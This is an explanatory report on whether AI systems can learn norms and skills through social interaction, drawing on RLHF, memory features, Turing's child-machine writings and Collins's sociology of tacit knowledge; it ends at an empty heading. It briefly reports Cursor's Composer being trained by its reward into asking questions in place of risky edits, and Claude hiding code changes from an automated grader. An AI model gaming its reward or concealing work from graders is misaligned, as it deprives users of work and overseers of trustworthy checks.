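# Whether AI systems can acquire norms and skills through social interaction with people

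## What it means for a machine to learn from people

Computer scientists and philosophers have long asked whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can acquire norms and skills through social interaction with people. A social norm is a rule of conduct that people follow because they believe others follow it and expect them to. A practical skill is the ability to carry out a task well under varying conditions, rather than to describe it. People learn much of both from one another, often without anyone trying to teach. The British mathematician Alan Turing argued in the late 1940s that a machine, like a child, would have to learn through contact with people. Today's systems instead get most of their abilities from processing enormous quantities of text.

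In this report, social interaction means an exchange in which what the learner does changes what the other party does next. An apprentice who watches a film of a chef learns from a person without interacting with one. The two interact if the chef sees her tear the dough and tells her to be gentler.

A hypothetical restaurant robot can illustrate these distinctions. An AI system controls the robot, which has cameras, a microphone, a speaker and two arms, and works beside four cooks. It must learn the kitchen's norms, such as calling out "behind" when passing behind a colleague and not touching another cook's station, even to tidy it. It must also learn skills such as folding dough, where the right pressure depends on how wet the dough is and how long it has rested. Nobody in the kitchen has written any of this down. The example goes beyond current technology. The *International AI Safety Report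 2026* (2026), which reviewed evidence published before December 2025, listed household work with robots among the tasks that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not perform.

### Records and ratings

The robot's controller would probably start as current language models do, by learning from the records people leave. A language model is a neural network, a web of simple units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer has the network predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage of text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

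Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, which the US company released in July 2026, was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. It lists video and audio as "not applicable", though some speech may have been included as transcripts, since the company names speech-to-text models among the sources of its synthetic data. A model trained this way may have processed many descriptions of cooks calling out "behind" but no recording of a cook doing it.

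Pretraining on a book, such as a kitchen memoir, is not social interaction, because the writer finished it without regard to the model and the model's predictions will not change it.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow rules of conduct. Developers therefore add post-training, a later stage that shapes how the model behaves, often using ratings from people they pay.

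1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. A worker reads them and marks the better one.
3. From many such choices the developer trains a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. In the common version, the probability that a worker prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%.
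4. The model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, where reinforcement learning means training by reward and penalty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 confirms that the company engages workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also states that post-training aims to make the model act in line with a constitution, the company's written account of the values it wants the model to have. So both the raters and a document guide the process. Outsiders can hardly tell how much each contributes because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, the public knows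 little about how developers build the most advanced models.

Rating is only half of an exchange. The worker's choice depends on what the model wrote, but the worker then moves on to another pair of answers, and the choice reaches the model later, along with many others, through the reward model. If the restaurant photographed the robot's loaves in pairs and paid strangers to tick the better one, the strangers would shape the robot's baking without ever dealing with the robot. When a developer gathers new ratings on each updated model, raters do respond to the changes that earlier ratings produced, but this happens slowly, and an individual rater may never see the effect of their own judgement.

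### Conversation, memory and changes to the weights

During a shift, the head chef tells the robot to call out when it passes Ana, one of the cooks. The instruction is added to the model's context, and the robot's behaviour changes even though the model's weights don't. This is called in-context learning. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) gives a simple example in which a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains that the answer was supposed to be one word. A model can often correct its answer after seeing such a complaint. This is social interaction in the full sense, because the user reacts to the model's answer and the model changes its next answer in response.

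A model normally keeps little of what it picks up in a conversation once the conversation is over. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article, explains that praise in a chat has no effect on the weights, which developers freeze when they release a model. When a chatbot appears to remember a user, the software is drawing on a separate store of notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* recounts that ChatGPT's store began in April 2024 as a list of facts, which the system mostly added to on a clear cue such as "remember". From April 2025 a background process also gathered material from past chats. The 2026 version revises its summary as time passes, so that a trip planned for July is later recorded as a trip taken in July. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can inspect, correct or delete the summary, and the store does not keep every detail of every conversation.

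Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own scores for how well the notes work. Between 2025 and 2026, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. Even in OpenAI's tests of its own product, ChatGPT still failed to follow many preferences.

A robot told on Friday to announce itself when walking behind Ana could store the instruction as a memory. The instruction would still hold on Monday, provided the software included that memory in the robot's input. A second robot with identical weights but no such memory would walk behind Ana in silence.

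If live correction changed the weights, the robot would need no card. The chef would stop it in the middle of a fold, and the correction would change how it made the next one. Something close to this already exists in software. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor updates its programming model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the result for regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In the company's own comparison, a measure of how many of the model's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. So the rule that a model's weights are frozen at release has at least one exception, if the releases are frequent enough.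 The exchange is two-way, but it is between the model and its users as a group. A programmer who objects at noon may be working with a changed model by evening, and the change will reflect everyone's objections together.

Kleine Buening and colleagues want to extract a lesson from what one person says. Their method computes the probability of each token in the model's original answer twice, once as the conversation stood and once with the user's reply added. The training signal for a token is

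A = log [ P(token, given the conversation and the reply) / P(token, given the conversation alone) ].

If the complaint lowered the probability of a token in the superfluous phrase "water is wet" from 0.8 to 0.1 (figures made up for illustration), A would be about −2.1, and training would make that token less likely in future. In effect, the method stores in the weights what the model learned from the context. After training on about 14,000 real conversations, Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts.

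These gains are modest, but their size matters less here than how the models were trained. The models learned from conversations that people had held with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, and never talked with those people themselves. By the definition above, they learned from records. When Kleine Buening and colleagues did let a model adapt over a continuing exchange, they used simulated users instead of people. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that future models must learn from natural human interaction, but they too trained on conversations derived from WildChat, the collection of chatbot logs from which the 14,000 came.

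Ordinary conversations with commercial systems can also become training records. According to Anthropic's training summary for Claude Opus 5, chats and coding sessions may be used for training if the user sends feedback or otherwise allows it. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) gives much the same account of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, released in September and October 2026. OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts for training when the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on, and by default it excludes chats from business and education workspaces. A correction collected this way reaches a later model long after the conversation has ended, as a tiny part of a very large collection of data.

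Opinions differ on whether that is a serious loss. The essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that the labs are throwing away their most valuable data. It also presents the opposing view that a model able to hold six months of work experience in its context might never need to change its weights. In the kitchen example, the question is whether a long enough card can replace practice, which seems more plausible for learning to call out than for learning to fold dough.

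### Three grades of acquisition

Suppose the robot now calls out "behind", however it came to do so. Saying that it has acquired the norm could mean any of three things, and the same is true of a skill.

| Grade | Calling out "behind" | Folding dough |
|---|---|---|
| Acting in accord with it | The robot calls out whenever it passes close to a cook's back. | It folds the usual dough as the chef folds it. |
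| Applying it correctly to new cases | It calls out to a delivery driver who has wandered in, and warns a cook crouching at a low oven. | It eases off when a new flour makes the dough slack. |
| Treating it as a standard | After passing in silence it takes the rebuke and calls out next time. It also notices when a cook forgets. | It counts a torn fold as a bad one even if nobody saw, and changes its pressure when the chef objects. |

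A machine can easily match a norm in its outward behavior. Cooks call "behind" to warn people they are passing, and a motion sensor wired to a loudspeaker could make the same call without having learned any manners. A robot applies the rule correctly only if it calls out when that is needed to keep people away from knives and hot pans. Treating the rule as a standard here means noticing breaches and accepting correction, which leaves open whether the machine feels anything. This is only a partial account of what norms and skills involve.

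Composer shows that a model can act in accord with a norm without applying it correctly. Cursor wanted the model to ask a clarifying question when a request was ambiguous, which is a sensible norm for any assistant. But the reward depended partly on the edits the model made, and it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Training therefore pushed it towards asking questions whenever an edit looked risky. Any one of those questions could have seemed conscientious. The fault became visible only as the share of responses with edits fell, and Jackson and colleagues had to change the reward to stop it.

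A machine can also identify a breach it did not avoid. During some training exercises, Anthropic saw Claude hide code changes from the automated system that graded its work. The company later gave its models records of these sessions and asked for a summary, without mentioning the hidden changes. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned them 96.2% of the time. This is good evidence that the model can report a breach, but weaker evidence that it treats it as one, because that would also require the model to act differently the next time it could fool a grader.

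The answer to the title question therefore depends on the grade. If accord is enough, AI systems can acquire many norms through social interaction, because a model that rewords its reply after a complaint has conformed through an exchange with a person. Correct application has to be shown on cases the machine has not met before, which are hard to identify when the training text exceeds 10 trillion tokens. Whether a model can treat a norm as a standard depends largely on how long a correction must last. A model with frozen weights can accept the chef's rebuke and act on it for the rest of the conversation, or for as long as the note stays in its memory, but this will not satisfy someone who expects the lesson to become part of the learner.

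However well a robot follows a norm, showing how it learned the norm takes separate evidence. If a kitchen robot calls out "behind" when passing a cook on its first morning, before anyone has spoken to it, it had already learned the norm from the records and ratings used to train it. We can credit the cooks only with behavior that changes in response to them.

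## Turing's argument that a learning machine needs contact with people

Between 1947 and 1951, Turing discussed the idea that a machine would have to learn from people as a pupil does in a lecture, a technical report, a philosophy paper and a radio talk. All four are in *The Essential Turing* (2004), a posthumous collection of his work edited by Jack Copeland, who also wrote the commentary. Their claims vary. In some places Turing says only that it is unfair to judge a machine before it has spent time with people. Elsewhere he says that such contact would help it, and in a few sentences he comes close to saying that every machine would need it.

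### Unfair, helpful or necessary

In February 1947 Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), the computer he was designing for the National Physical Laboratory. Towards the end he addressed an objection from logic. For certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine built for the task must sometimes fail to answer, whereas a mathematician would look for a new method of proof. Turing replied that we forgive mathematicians the mistakes they make when trying new methods, so it is unfair to forbid the machine to make any. He added that mathematicians have had a long training, and that in fairness "the machine must be allowed to have contact with human beings" so that it could adapt to their standards. He suggested chess, because the opponent's moves would provide the contact.

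Turing repeated his plea for fairness to machines in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he wrote for the National Physical Laboratory in 1948. He argued that it would be unfair to expect a machine straight from the factory to compete with a university graduate, who has had twenty years or more of contact with people, including teachers who were deliberately trying to change his behaviour. On its own, this argument is about when to test a machine, and it leaves open whether contact with people would change the result.

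*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) gives a reason to think that contact with people would help. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might produce a program that could pass for a person in conversation, if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would be much simpler, and then having people teach it the rest. His argument is that teaching would save labour, not that a machine can't do without it, since by his own estimate sixty programmers might write the full program in fifty years.

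In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk he gave on BBC radio in about 1951, Turing said that education would "in practice be an essential" to producing a reasonably intelligent machine in a reasonably short time. The qualifications about practice and time matter because he had conceded shortly before that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well on any range of tests, although it would give itself away by repeating mistakes it could not correct. His only support for the claim about education was the analogy with human beings.

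Turing made only one unqualified claim that contact with people is necessary, and it was about humans rather than machines. In 1948 he wrote that the isolated man "does not develop any intellectual power" and that a person has to spend about twenty years absorbing the techniques of those around him. Applying this to machines requires assuming that a machine resembles a person in the relevant way. Turing based this assumption on his view of how the brain became organised.

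### How training organises a machine

Turing accepted that some parts of the brain are definite circuits for definite jobs, such as breathing, sneezing, and following a moving object with the eyes. He thought the same was probably true of the simpler analysis of shapes and sounds, but intellectual activities seemed to him too varied to work this way. For example, people in England and France speak different languages because the linguistic parts of their brains have been trained differently, not because those parts grow differently. He concluded that the infant's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, is an "unorganised machine", meaning one built from standard parts in a largely random arrangement, and that training can organise it. The idea also appealed to him because genes would not have to specify very much.

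One of the unorganised machines Turing described was a network of simple units in which every connection ran through a switch that a trainer could set. He claimed that with enough units and the right settings, such a network would do any required job. Copeland points out that the network as Turing specified it cannot perform some simple logical operations, but that using the switches in pairs fixes this.

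A teacher, however, cannot alter a pupil's brain directly. Turing therefore distinguished "screwdriver interference", which replaces parts of a machine, from "paper interference", which only gives the machine information that changes its behaviour. He argued that the two differ less than they seem to, because a universal machine can imitate any other computing machine once it has a description of that machine. A new description can therefore change its behaviour as much as new parts would. The head chef's instruction to call out when passing Ana is paper interference, and it substitutes for new parts only as long as the robot retains it.

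Teaching also requires communication between teacher and pupil. Turing took the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that almost any means of communication will do if it works in both directions.

If all this is right, teaching could turn a simple machine into a capable one, but that does not rule out other methods. In the 1947 lecture, Turing said that a mathematician's training is "not unlike putting instruction tables into a machine". Instruction tables are what we now call programs. If he was right, someone who knew what the training produces in the mathematician could write it as a program and load it into a machine without any teaching.

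In his 1948 report, Turing remarked that people pick up and apply very complicated rules by long experience "without being able to enunciate them at all". He was thinking of something like irregular verbs, but the same is true of cooks who handle dough. When people cannot explain how they do something, a programmer cannot write the ability into a machine from their explanation, and the machine has to learn it from what they do. This seems a better reason for contact with people than the comparison with infancy.

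### Techniques that nobody finds alone

Turing also had an argument for contact that does not depend on how brains develop. In 1948 he suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of search. Many problems have the form "find a number n such that ...", including the problem of finding a suitable program, because every program corresponds to a number. That number would normally lie between 2^1,000 and 2^1,000,000. Even 2^1,000 has 302 digits, so trying the numbers in order is hopeless.

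People cope because they build on what others have learned. Turing called a whole community's search for new techniques a "cultural search", by analogy with evolution's search for combinations of genes that survive. Each person takes over existing techniques, perhaps does a little research, and passes on a very few discoveries. A new cook can learn in a minute how long dough has to rest, because earlier cooks worked it out through many failed batches. A robot cut off from their results would have to repeat that trial and error.

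An isolated learner may do badly because it lacks what the community has already worked out, but it might find much of that in a book. Turing gave no example to support his remark that an isolated man does not develop any intellectual power. A real case would be hard to interpret, since a child kept away from people has probably gone without care, and perhaps food, as well as teaching.

Turing was clearer about what an education should produce, which he called discipline and initiative. Discipline is the reliable execution of orders, and a universal machine has it in its most extreme form. Turing wrote that a person trained only to that point would have no common sense. He would obey the most ridiculous orders, then sink into a coma until someone gave him another. Similarly, a kitchen robot with only discipline would keep calling "behind" in an empty room if its instructions said so. Turing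 defined initiative only as whatever intelligence needs in addition to discipline.

Turing described two ways to give a machine both discipline and initiative. Programmers could start with an ordinary computer, which is already fully disciplined, and let it make more and more of its own choices until its behaviour followed from a few general principles. Or a teacher could start with an unorganised machine and try to instil both qualities together. Turing recommended trying both methods, which suggests he did not believe that only a taught machine could succeed.

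### Pleasure, pain and a five-situation machine

In 1948 Turing also tried to educate a machine, which he simulated with pencil and paper because he had no working computer. He called the design a P-type machine, with the P standing for pleasure and pain. It shows what a teacher can and cannot do with rewards and punishments.

The machine is in one of N numbered situations, and in each it performs an action and then moves on. From situation *s* it goes to the remainder of either 2*s* (alternative 0) or 2*s* + 1 (alternative 1) on division by N. In some situations the choice depends on a memory unit, in others on a "sense line" that the teacher can set to 0 or 1, and in the rest on a table entry that pleasure and pain can affect. The machine's builder fixes which situations are of which kind, and teaching cannot change this.

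An entry in the table can be in three conditions:

- **Uncertain.** The machine picks 0 or 1 at random and records its pick as tentative.
- **Tentative.** The machine repeats the recorded pick. Pain turns the entry back to uncertain, and pleasure makes it definite.
- **Definite.** The machine repeats the pick from then on, and neither signal has any effect.

Turing suggested writing the tentative entries in pencil and the definite ones in ink. The teacher's signal acts on every tentative entry at once, including those unrelated to the reason for sending it.

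Turing's worked example has five situations. Pleasure and pain can affect the machine's choices in situations 1, 2 and 3. The sense line determines its choice in situation 4, and a memory unit determines it in situation 5, which the machine never reaches. The machine shows the letter A in situations 1 and 4, and B in 2 and 3. The printed record of the run is missing one letter, which we can restore from the rules.

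| Step | Situation | Letter | How the machine chooses | Next situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | B | Uncertain; chance gives 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | A | Uncertain; chance gives 1 | 3 |
| 3 to 7 | 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 | B, A, B, A, B | Repeats its tentative picks | 1, 3, 1, 3, 1 |
| Pain | | | Both picks become uncertain | |
| 8 | 1 | A | Uncertain; chance gives 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | B | Uncertain; chance gives 0 | 4 |
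| 10 to 12 | 4, 4, 4 | A, A, A | Follows the sense line: 1, 1, 0 | 4, 4, 3 |
| 13 | 3 | B | Uncertain; chance gives 1 | 2 |
| 14 | 2 | B | Repeats its tentative pick | 4 |

In situation 3, the random choice is 0. Twice 3 is 6, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, so the machine goes to situation 1. The random choice there is 1, and twice 1 plus 1 is 3, so the machine returns to situation 3. Both choices are now tentative, and the machine repeats them, showing B and A alternately. The teacher's pain signal erases both. The next time the machine chooses at random in situation 1, it gets 0 and leaves the loop for situation 2.

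The signal broke the cycle without indicating what the machine should do instead, so the machine got out of it by chance. The timing of a signal also matters, because if the teacher had sent pleasure during the cycle, both entries would have become definite and the machine would have alternated between B and A forever, whatever anyone did afterwards.

### Why the result disappointed him

Turing did turn a much larger P-type machine into a universal one, after giving it a systematic memory of 2^32 binary digits. He first ran it under continuous pain for thousands of moments, varying some of the sense lines, until he could tell from its visible actions which situation it was in. From this and further runs he reconstructed its table, and then he worked out what each uncertain entry should be. Finally he let the machine run freely, giving it pain for wrong choices and pleasure for right ones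 until the entries were as he wanted them. The finished machine's only operation on its data was to take two digits *p* and *q*, store 1 − *pq*, and go on to the next instruction. All the other operations of ordinary logic can be built from this one.

Turing called the technique he used in his 1948 experiment "perhaps a little disappointing" because it was not much like the way a child learns from a teacher. The teacher had fully worked out how the machine operated before training began, and used pleasure and pain to enter instructions very slowly. In the radio talk, Turing described a similar procedure as cheating. Arranging a machine's experiences to build it into a form decided in advance would be "almost on a par with having a man inside the machine". To prevent this, he wanted a schoolmaster with no detailed knowledge of the machine's inner workings to educate it, a condition his 1948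 experiment would not have met.

Diane Proudfoot adds in *Child machines* that the extra memory made the supposedly unorganised machine more organised than Turing's random networks, and that it learned so slowly that it needed a lot of teaching.

Learning from rewards and punishments is slow partly because they carry little information. Turing observed in 1950 that if a teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. He imagined a child learning the poem "Casabianca" by guessing at the text and being hit for every wrong guess. He therefore wanted "unemotional" channels for language, and would use rewards and punishments to teach the machine to act on what it heard. This limit on information also applies in post-training, where a paid rater's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit. A spoken instruction,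 such as a chef's "call out when you pass Ana," conveys much more.

In the radio talk, Turing suggested how words and looks might replace the cane. The machine, which he did not build, would keep a record of everything said to it and every move it had made, indexed so that it could look up similar situations and their outcomes. At first it might choose whatever had worked most often in the past. If the schoolmaster's expressions of anger had regularly gone with pain, the machine would come to treat anger as something to avoid. This is close to an account of how a machine could become sensitive to social sanctions, the frowns and rebukes by which people enforce a norm.

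### The first programs to be taught

Anthony Oettinger got further in 1951 with a real computer, the EDSAC at Cambridge, for which he wrote what Copeland regards as the earliest working programs that could learn. With one of them, a teacher presented a stimulus and then expressed approval or disapproval of the program's response. As training went on, the program made fewer errors, and progressively weaker stimuli triggered the response it had learned. Oettinger placed its performance roughly at the level of conditioned reflexes, but thought an observer would have trouble working out the mechanism from the behaviour.

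This interaction was modest but fully social, and it supports the claim that contact with people helps, at least with reflexes.

Oettinger applied Turing's phrase "child machine" to his other program, which shopped in a simulated mall of eight shops. When sent for an article it had not met before, it tried shops at random until it found the article, memorising a few of the things each shop stocked along the way. The next time it was sent for that article, it went straight to the right shop. Nobody approved or disapproved of its route. One of the first two learning programs therefore learned from a person and the other from its surroundings, and the appropriate method depended on the task. The shopping program did not need a person's feedback because the shops stayed where they were and it could find out what they sold by looking.

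Christopher Strachey, a schoolmaster who had written a program to play draughts, sent Turing a letter that same year with his own analysis of learning from a teacher. The teacher shows a few special cases of a rule. The pupil generalises by picking out the important features the cases share, then tries the rule on further cases and asks questions about it. A pupil can generalise from the examples in a good textbook, but needs someone to answer questions. If Strachey was right, a learner without contact is likely to have trouble once it has formed a rule and does not know how far the rule extends. For example, a robot that has concluded that cooks call out to one another would still have to find out whether the rule applies to delivery drivers.

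### How much a learner has to start with

Turing's child machine would save work only if it was simple. In 1950 he compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets", though he offered this as a hope. Later in the same paper he considered building in a complete system of logical inference instead, and remarked that opinions might vary on how complex the child machine should be.

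A learning machine's initial mechanism will probably need to be fairly complex. A kitten in a family home hears much of the same talk as the baby but does not learn to speak, so contact with people is of little use to a learner that lacks the means to learn from it. Even Turing's P-type machine started with some built-in structure. Its designer had decided which situations were open to teaching and what pain did to a tentative entry, and the machine could not have learned either of these from its teacher.

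Turing knew that inheritance and social contact depend on each other, but he stressed that intelligence needs contact. He wrote that a wolf that acquired a human cortex by mutation would gain little from it unless it lived among wolves that could already speak. This example does not show how much a learner must inherit before it can benefit from contact.

Later researchers who took up Turing's idea of a child machine have tended to build more into the machine at the start, or at least to aim for more. The computer scientist Donald Michie, who had discussed the idea with Turing during the war, held that teacher and machine must have a rapport, because without it they have no dependable channel of communication and the teaching will probably fail. According to Proudfoot, roboticists who follow this line want machines that can detect faces, work out what another person is looking at and attend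 to the same thing, and distinguish their own beliefs from other people's. They intend the machines to acquire these abilities gradually, as infants do, but ordinary lessons already depend on them. A robot that cannot tell which bowl a chef is pointing at will learn little from the chef's advice about it. Turing's premise that a channel exists therefore assumes that the learner already has some of the abilities needed for communication.

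### Chess without people

Turing's favourite example, chess, now counts against the strongest reading of his argument. In the 1947 lecture, he liked chess because the opponent's moves would give the machine contact with people. In the 1948 report, he liked it for a different reason, listing it among the fields that need little contact with the outside world because a machine would only need a way to see the board and announce its moves. In the radio talk, he expected a machine without hands or feet to spend most of its time on games "such as Chess and GO".

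In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that learned both games by playing against itself. Its developers gave it the rules but no human games to study, and it came to play better than any person. A copy of the program could replace the human opponent who was meant to give the machine contact with people. This might not have surprised Turing, who predicted in the radio talk that thinking machines would be able to "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". If the claim is that a machine needs human partners to become highly skilled, AlphaZero refutes it for chess.

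The usual reply is that chess has fixed rules and human standards do not. A program can check whether a position is checkmate, so two copies of a machine can play millions of games and score every one correctly with nobody present. Two kitchen robots practising together at night could learn not to collide, and might even settle on a beep as a warning. But they could not discover that Ana expects to hear the word "behind", or that she minds when someone tidies her station, because those are facts about Ana and her colleagues. Turing's 1947 wording holds up well here because he said that a machine needs contact with people to adapt to their standards, which AlphaZero never had to do.

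The reply works better for norms than for skills. A robot could measure whether a loaf has risen, and once somebody has specified a good loaf, it might learn a lot about folding dough by practising alone. The reply also does not show that a machine can acquire human standards only through live exchange. The rules of chess are human conventions too, and AlphaZero's programmers supplied them directly. Programmers cannot do the same with the kitchen's norms while these remain unwritten, but people have described many other kitchens. Turing's argument does not settle whether a machine could learn the cooks' standards by reading, because he counted both conversation and everything else that a person sees or hears as "interference".

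## Whether reading what people wrote amounts to being socialised

Turing counted both being taught and reading a book as "interference". The sociologist Harry Collins thinks the difference between them matters a great deal. He argues that reading cannot replace socialisation, the process by which people come to share a group's language, norms and unstated understandings by taking part in its life. Collins has studied how scientists learn from one another since the early 1970s, including 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists. In 2024 he applied this work to language models in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, and he has since developed the argument with the computer scientist Simon Thorne and others.

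### From groups to machines

Collins's argument has five steps.

1. Knowledge belongs to groups. English, for example, existed before any living speaker was born.
2. Individuals draw their knowledge from the groups they live in.
3. To do so they need socialisation, which has three stages. In the family a child learns to speak and picks up its first moral concepts. School and the wider society come next, followed by specialist groups such as a profession.
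4. A language model misses the family stage. It starts part-way through the second stage, and from text alone.
5. It therefore lacks the basis on which people learn what truth is and what moral concepts mean. Post-training tries to supply this after the event, and Collins calls it "retrospective socialisation".

Collins means the first step literally. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, explains that Collins locates one important kind of knowledge in society itself, and compares the connections between people's brains to those between the neurons of a single brain. In Collins's account, individuals are parasites on what the society knows. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins confuses "collective" with "social". Evidence that people learn by dealing with one another shows that learning is social, but not that the group holds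 knowledge beyond what its members hold. Turner has a point, but the argument about machines doesn't need the claim that groups hold knowledge of their own. A newcomer may still have to work in the kitchen to learn the rule about calling "behind", whether the rule belongs to the kitchen or only to its four cooks.

The last step matters more because it concerns what a model that has only read would lack. Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), a news release about the group's latest paper, describes a "classroom sensibility" that people develop from an early age. Along with facts, children learn to judge whether information is reliable and whether they have enough evidence, and to admit when they are unsure.

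Retrospective socialisation, in which developers correct a model after it has learned from text, is meant to fill this gap. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, argue that it is unavoidable, because disreputable views are nearly as frequent in everyday talk online as respectable ones. A model that simply reproduced what it had read would repeat the misogyny and racism. A child usually hears "we don't say that" while still learning to talk. It is less clear why the timing of the correction should be decisive. Adults who emigrate or change religion adopt new moral standards, and some take them very seriously. Collins could answer that these adults already had a moral education to build on, but that leaves open whether a model can get such a foundation from text.

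### Knowledge that nobody has put into words

Text might not supply the foundation because people do not write down everything they know. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but have not put into words, or cannot. Collins's *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* distinguishes three kinds by what keeps people from writing them down.

- **Relational tacit knowledge** has stayed unspoken for no deep reason. Someone may be keeping a secret, or it may not occur to the head chef to mention that the left oven runs hot.
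- **Somatic tacit knowledge** is in the body, as with keeping one's balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks that people could in principle spell it out.
- **Collective tacit knowledge** concerns how to act within a society, and nobody can spell it out "as far as we can foresee".

All three usually occur together, and they feel the same to the learner. In Collins's example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, which is collective. The kitchen robot could measure its loaves to the millimetre and would still have to find out which ones this restaurant's customers would send back.

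Collins calls the human capacity to absorb collective knowledge from other people "socialness". A kitten lacks this capacity, even if it hears as much talk as a baby does.

The same concern with context underlies Collins's distinction between mimeomorphic and polimorphic actions. A salute is mimeomorphic, since a soldier can perform it by repeating the same movement, and a machine that copies the movement has copied the action. A greeting is polimorphic because what it means depends on context. Someone who says "good morning" to the same colleague five times before lunch may come across as joking, hostile or mad. Machines do well at mimeomorphic actions, including those in which people deliberately behave like mechanisms. Calling "behind" is close to a salute. Leaving Ana's station alone is more like a greeting, since a considerate colleague would tidy it for her on the day she burns her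 hand.

A learner may be able to understand a group's work without doing it. Collins is not a physicist and does not build detectors, yet in two tests he passed for a gravitational wave specialist. He calls this interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a specialist group's language, gained by talking with its members, without the ability to do their work. This idea complicates his case against language models. If people can gain so much of an expertise through conversation without any practice, perhaps language models can gain a good deal of it from written records of conversation.

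Collins, Evans and colleagues, in *The Face-to-Face Principle*, argue that all human communication, including writing, either takes place face to face or is rooted in communication that did. By face to face they mean in the same physical place, and they hold that people can become fluent in a common language only in this way. Language models are now fluent without having met anyone, which seems to refute the principle if it applies to every individual learner. The principle survives if "rooted" is taken loosely, because the people who wrote the training text learned to speak from other people, but in that sense a model's fluency is also rooted in face-to-face contact. The book's main claim is that a society could not produce sound knowledge if it relied mainly on remote communication, though it allows that individuals can produce such knowledge remotely.

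### Groups within groups

Collins describes society as groups nested inside larger groups, and calls this the fractal model because the pattern repeats at every scale. Gravitational wave specialists are a small group within physics, which is within science, which is within a society that shares a language. Each group has its own tacit knowledge. According to Cardiff University's summary of this research, some tacit knowledge, such as the ability to speak one's native language, is "ubiquitous", meaning that every member of a society has it.

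People normally enter the small groups through the large ones. A physicist learns to talk, goes to school, studies physics in general and only then joins a particular experiment. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) call this structured exposure and contrast it with the haphazard way language models gather text. They say that even Collins still could not make all the judgements that the specialists make, because he had no apprenticeship in physics as a whole.

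Collins leaves open the possibility that machines could be socialised. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* he had already allowed that some genius might explain the social tomorrow. Collins and Thorne describe what machine socialisation might take. They imagine taking a model that handles speech well and placing it in a community such as the gravitational wave physicists, where it would learn from the talk around it as Collins did. It would also need the broader grounding he lacked, in roughly the order people get it. They think the speech technology is nearly ready or already here, and they look forward to experiments on machines that would be unethical on humans.

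They also think it would be dangerous to feed models speech in general. Scientists keep their discussions reliable by controlling who belongs to the group. A model that learned continually from everyone's conversations would lack that control, and its developers could hardly correct so much material afterwards.

### A newborn who can read

Collins imagines a newborn who can already read and is given the internet, and asks whether this child could pick up from the screen what other children learn at home.

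The child would learn a great deal about growing up. The internet is full of parents asking for advice about a four-year-old who lies, and of replies to them, along with court reports, apologies, advice columns and long quarrels about who promised what. A child who absorbed all this could probably predict how a parent would react to a lie, and write a convincing apology. In the terms used earlier for the robot, the child might act in accord with honesty, and even apply it correctly to new cases, without ever having been caught lying or had to answer to anyone for a breach.

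The example is persuasive partly for the wrong reasons. A real baby left alone with a screen would suffer in ways that have nothing to do with knowledge, and no human child could read trillions of words. The word "read" is also ambiguous. If the newborn understands what it reads, it already has much of what the family is supposed to provide, including a language. If it only recognises the shapes of the letters, we still have to ask whether patterns in text can supply meaning, which is what the example was supposed to help us decide. The example shows what Collins thinks is missing, but it gives people who doubt that anything is missing no reason to change their minds.

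### What physicists decide not to read

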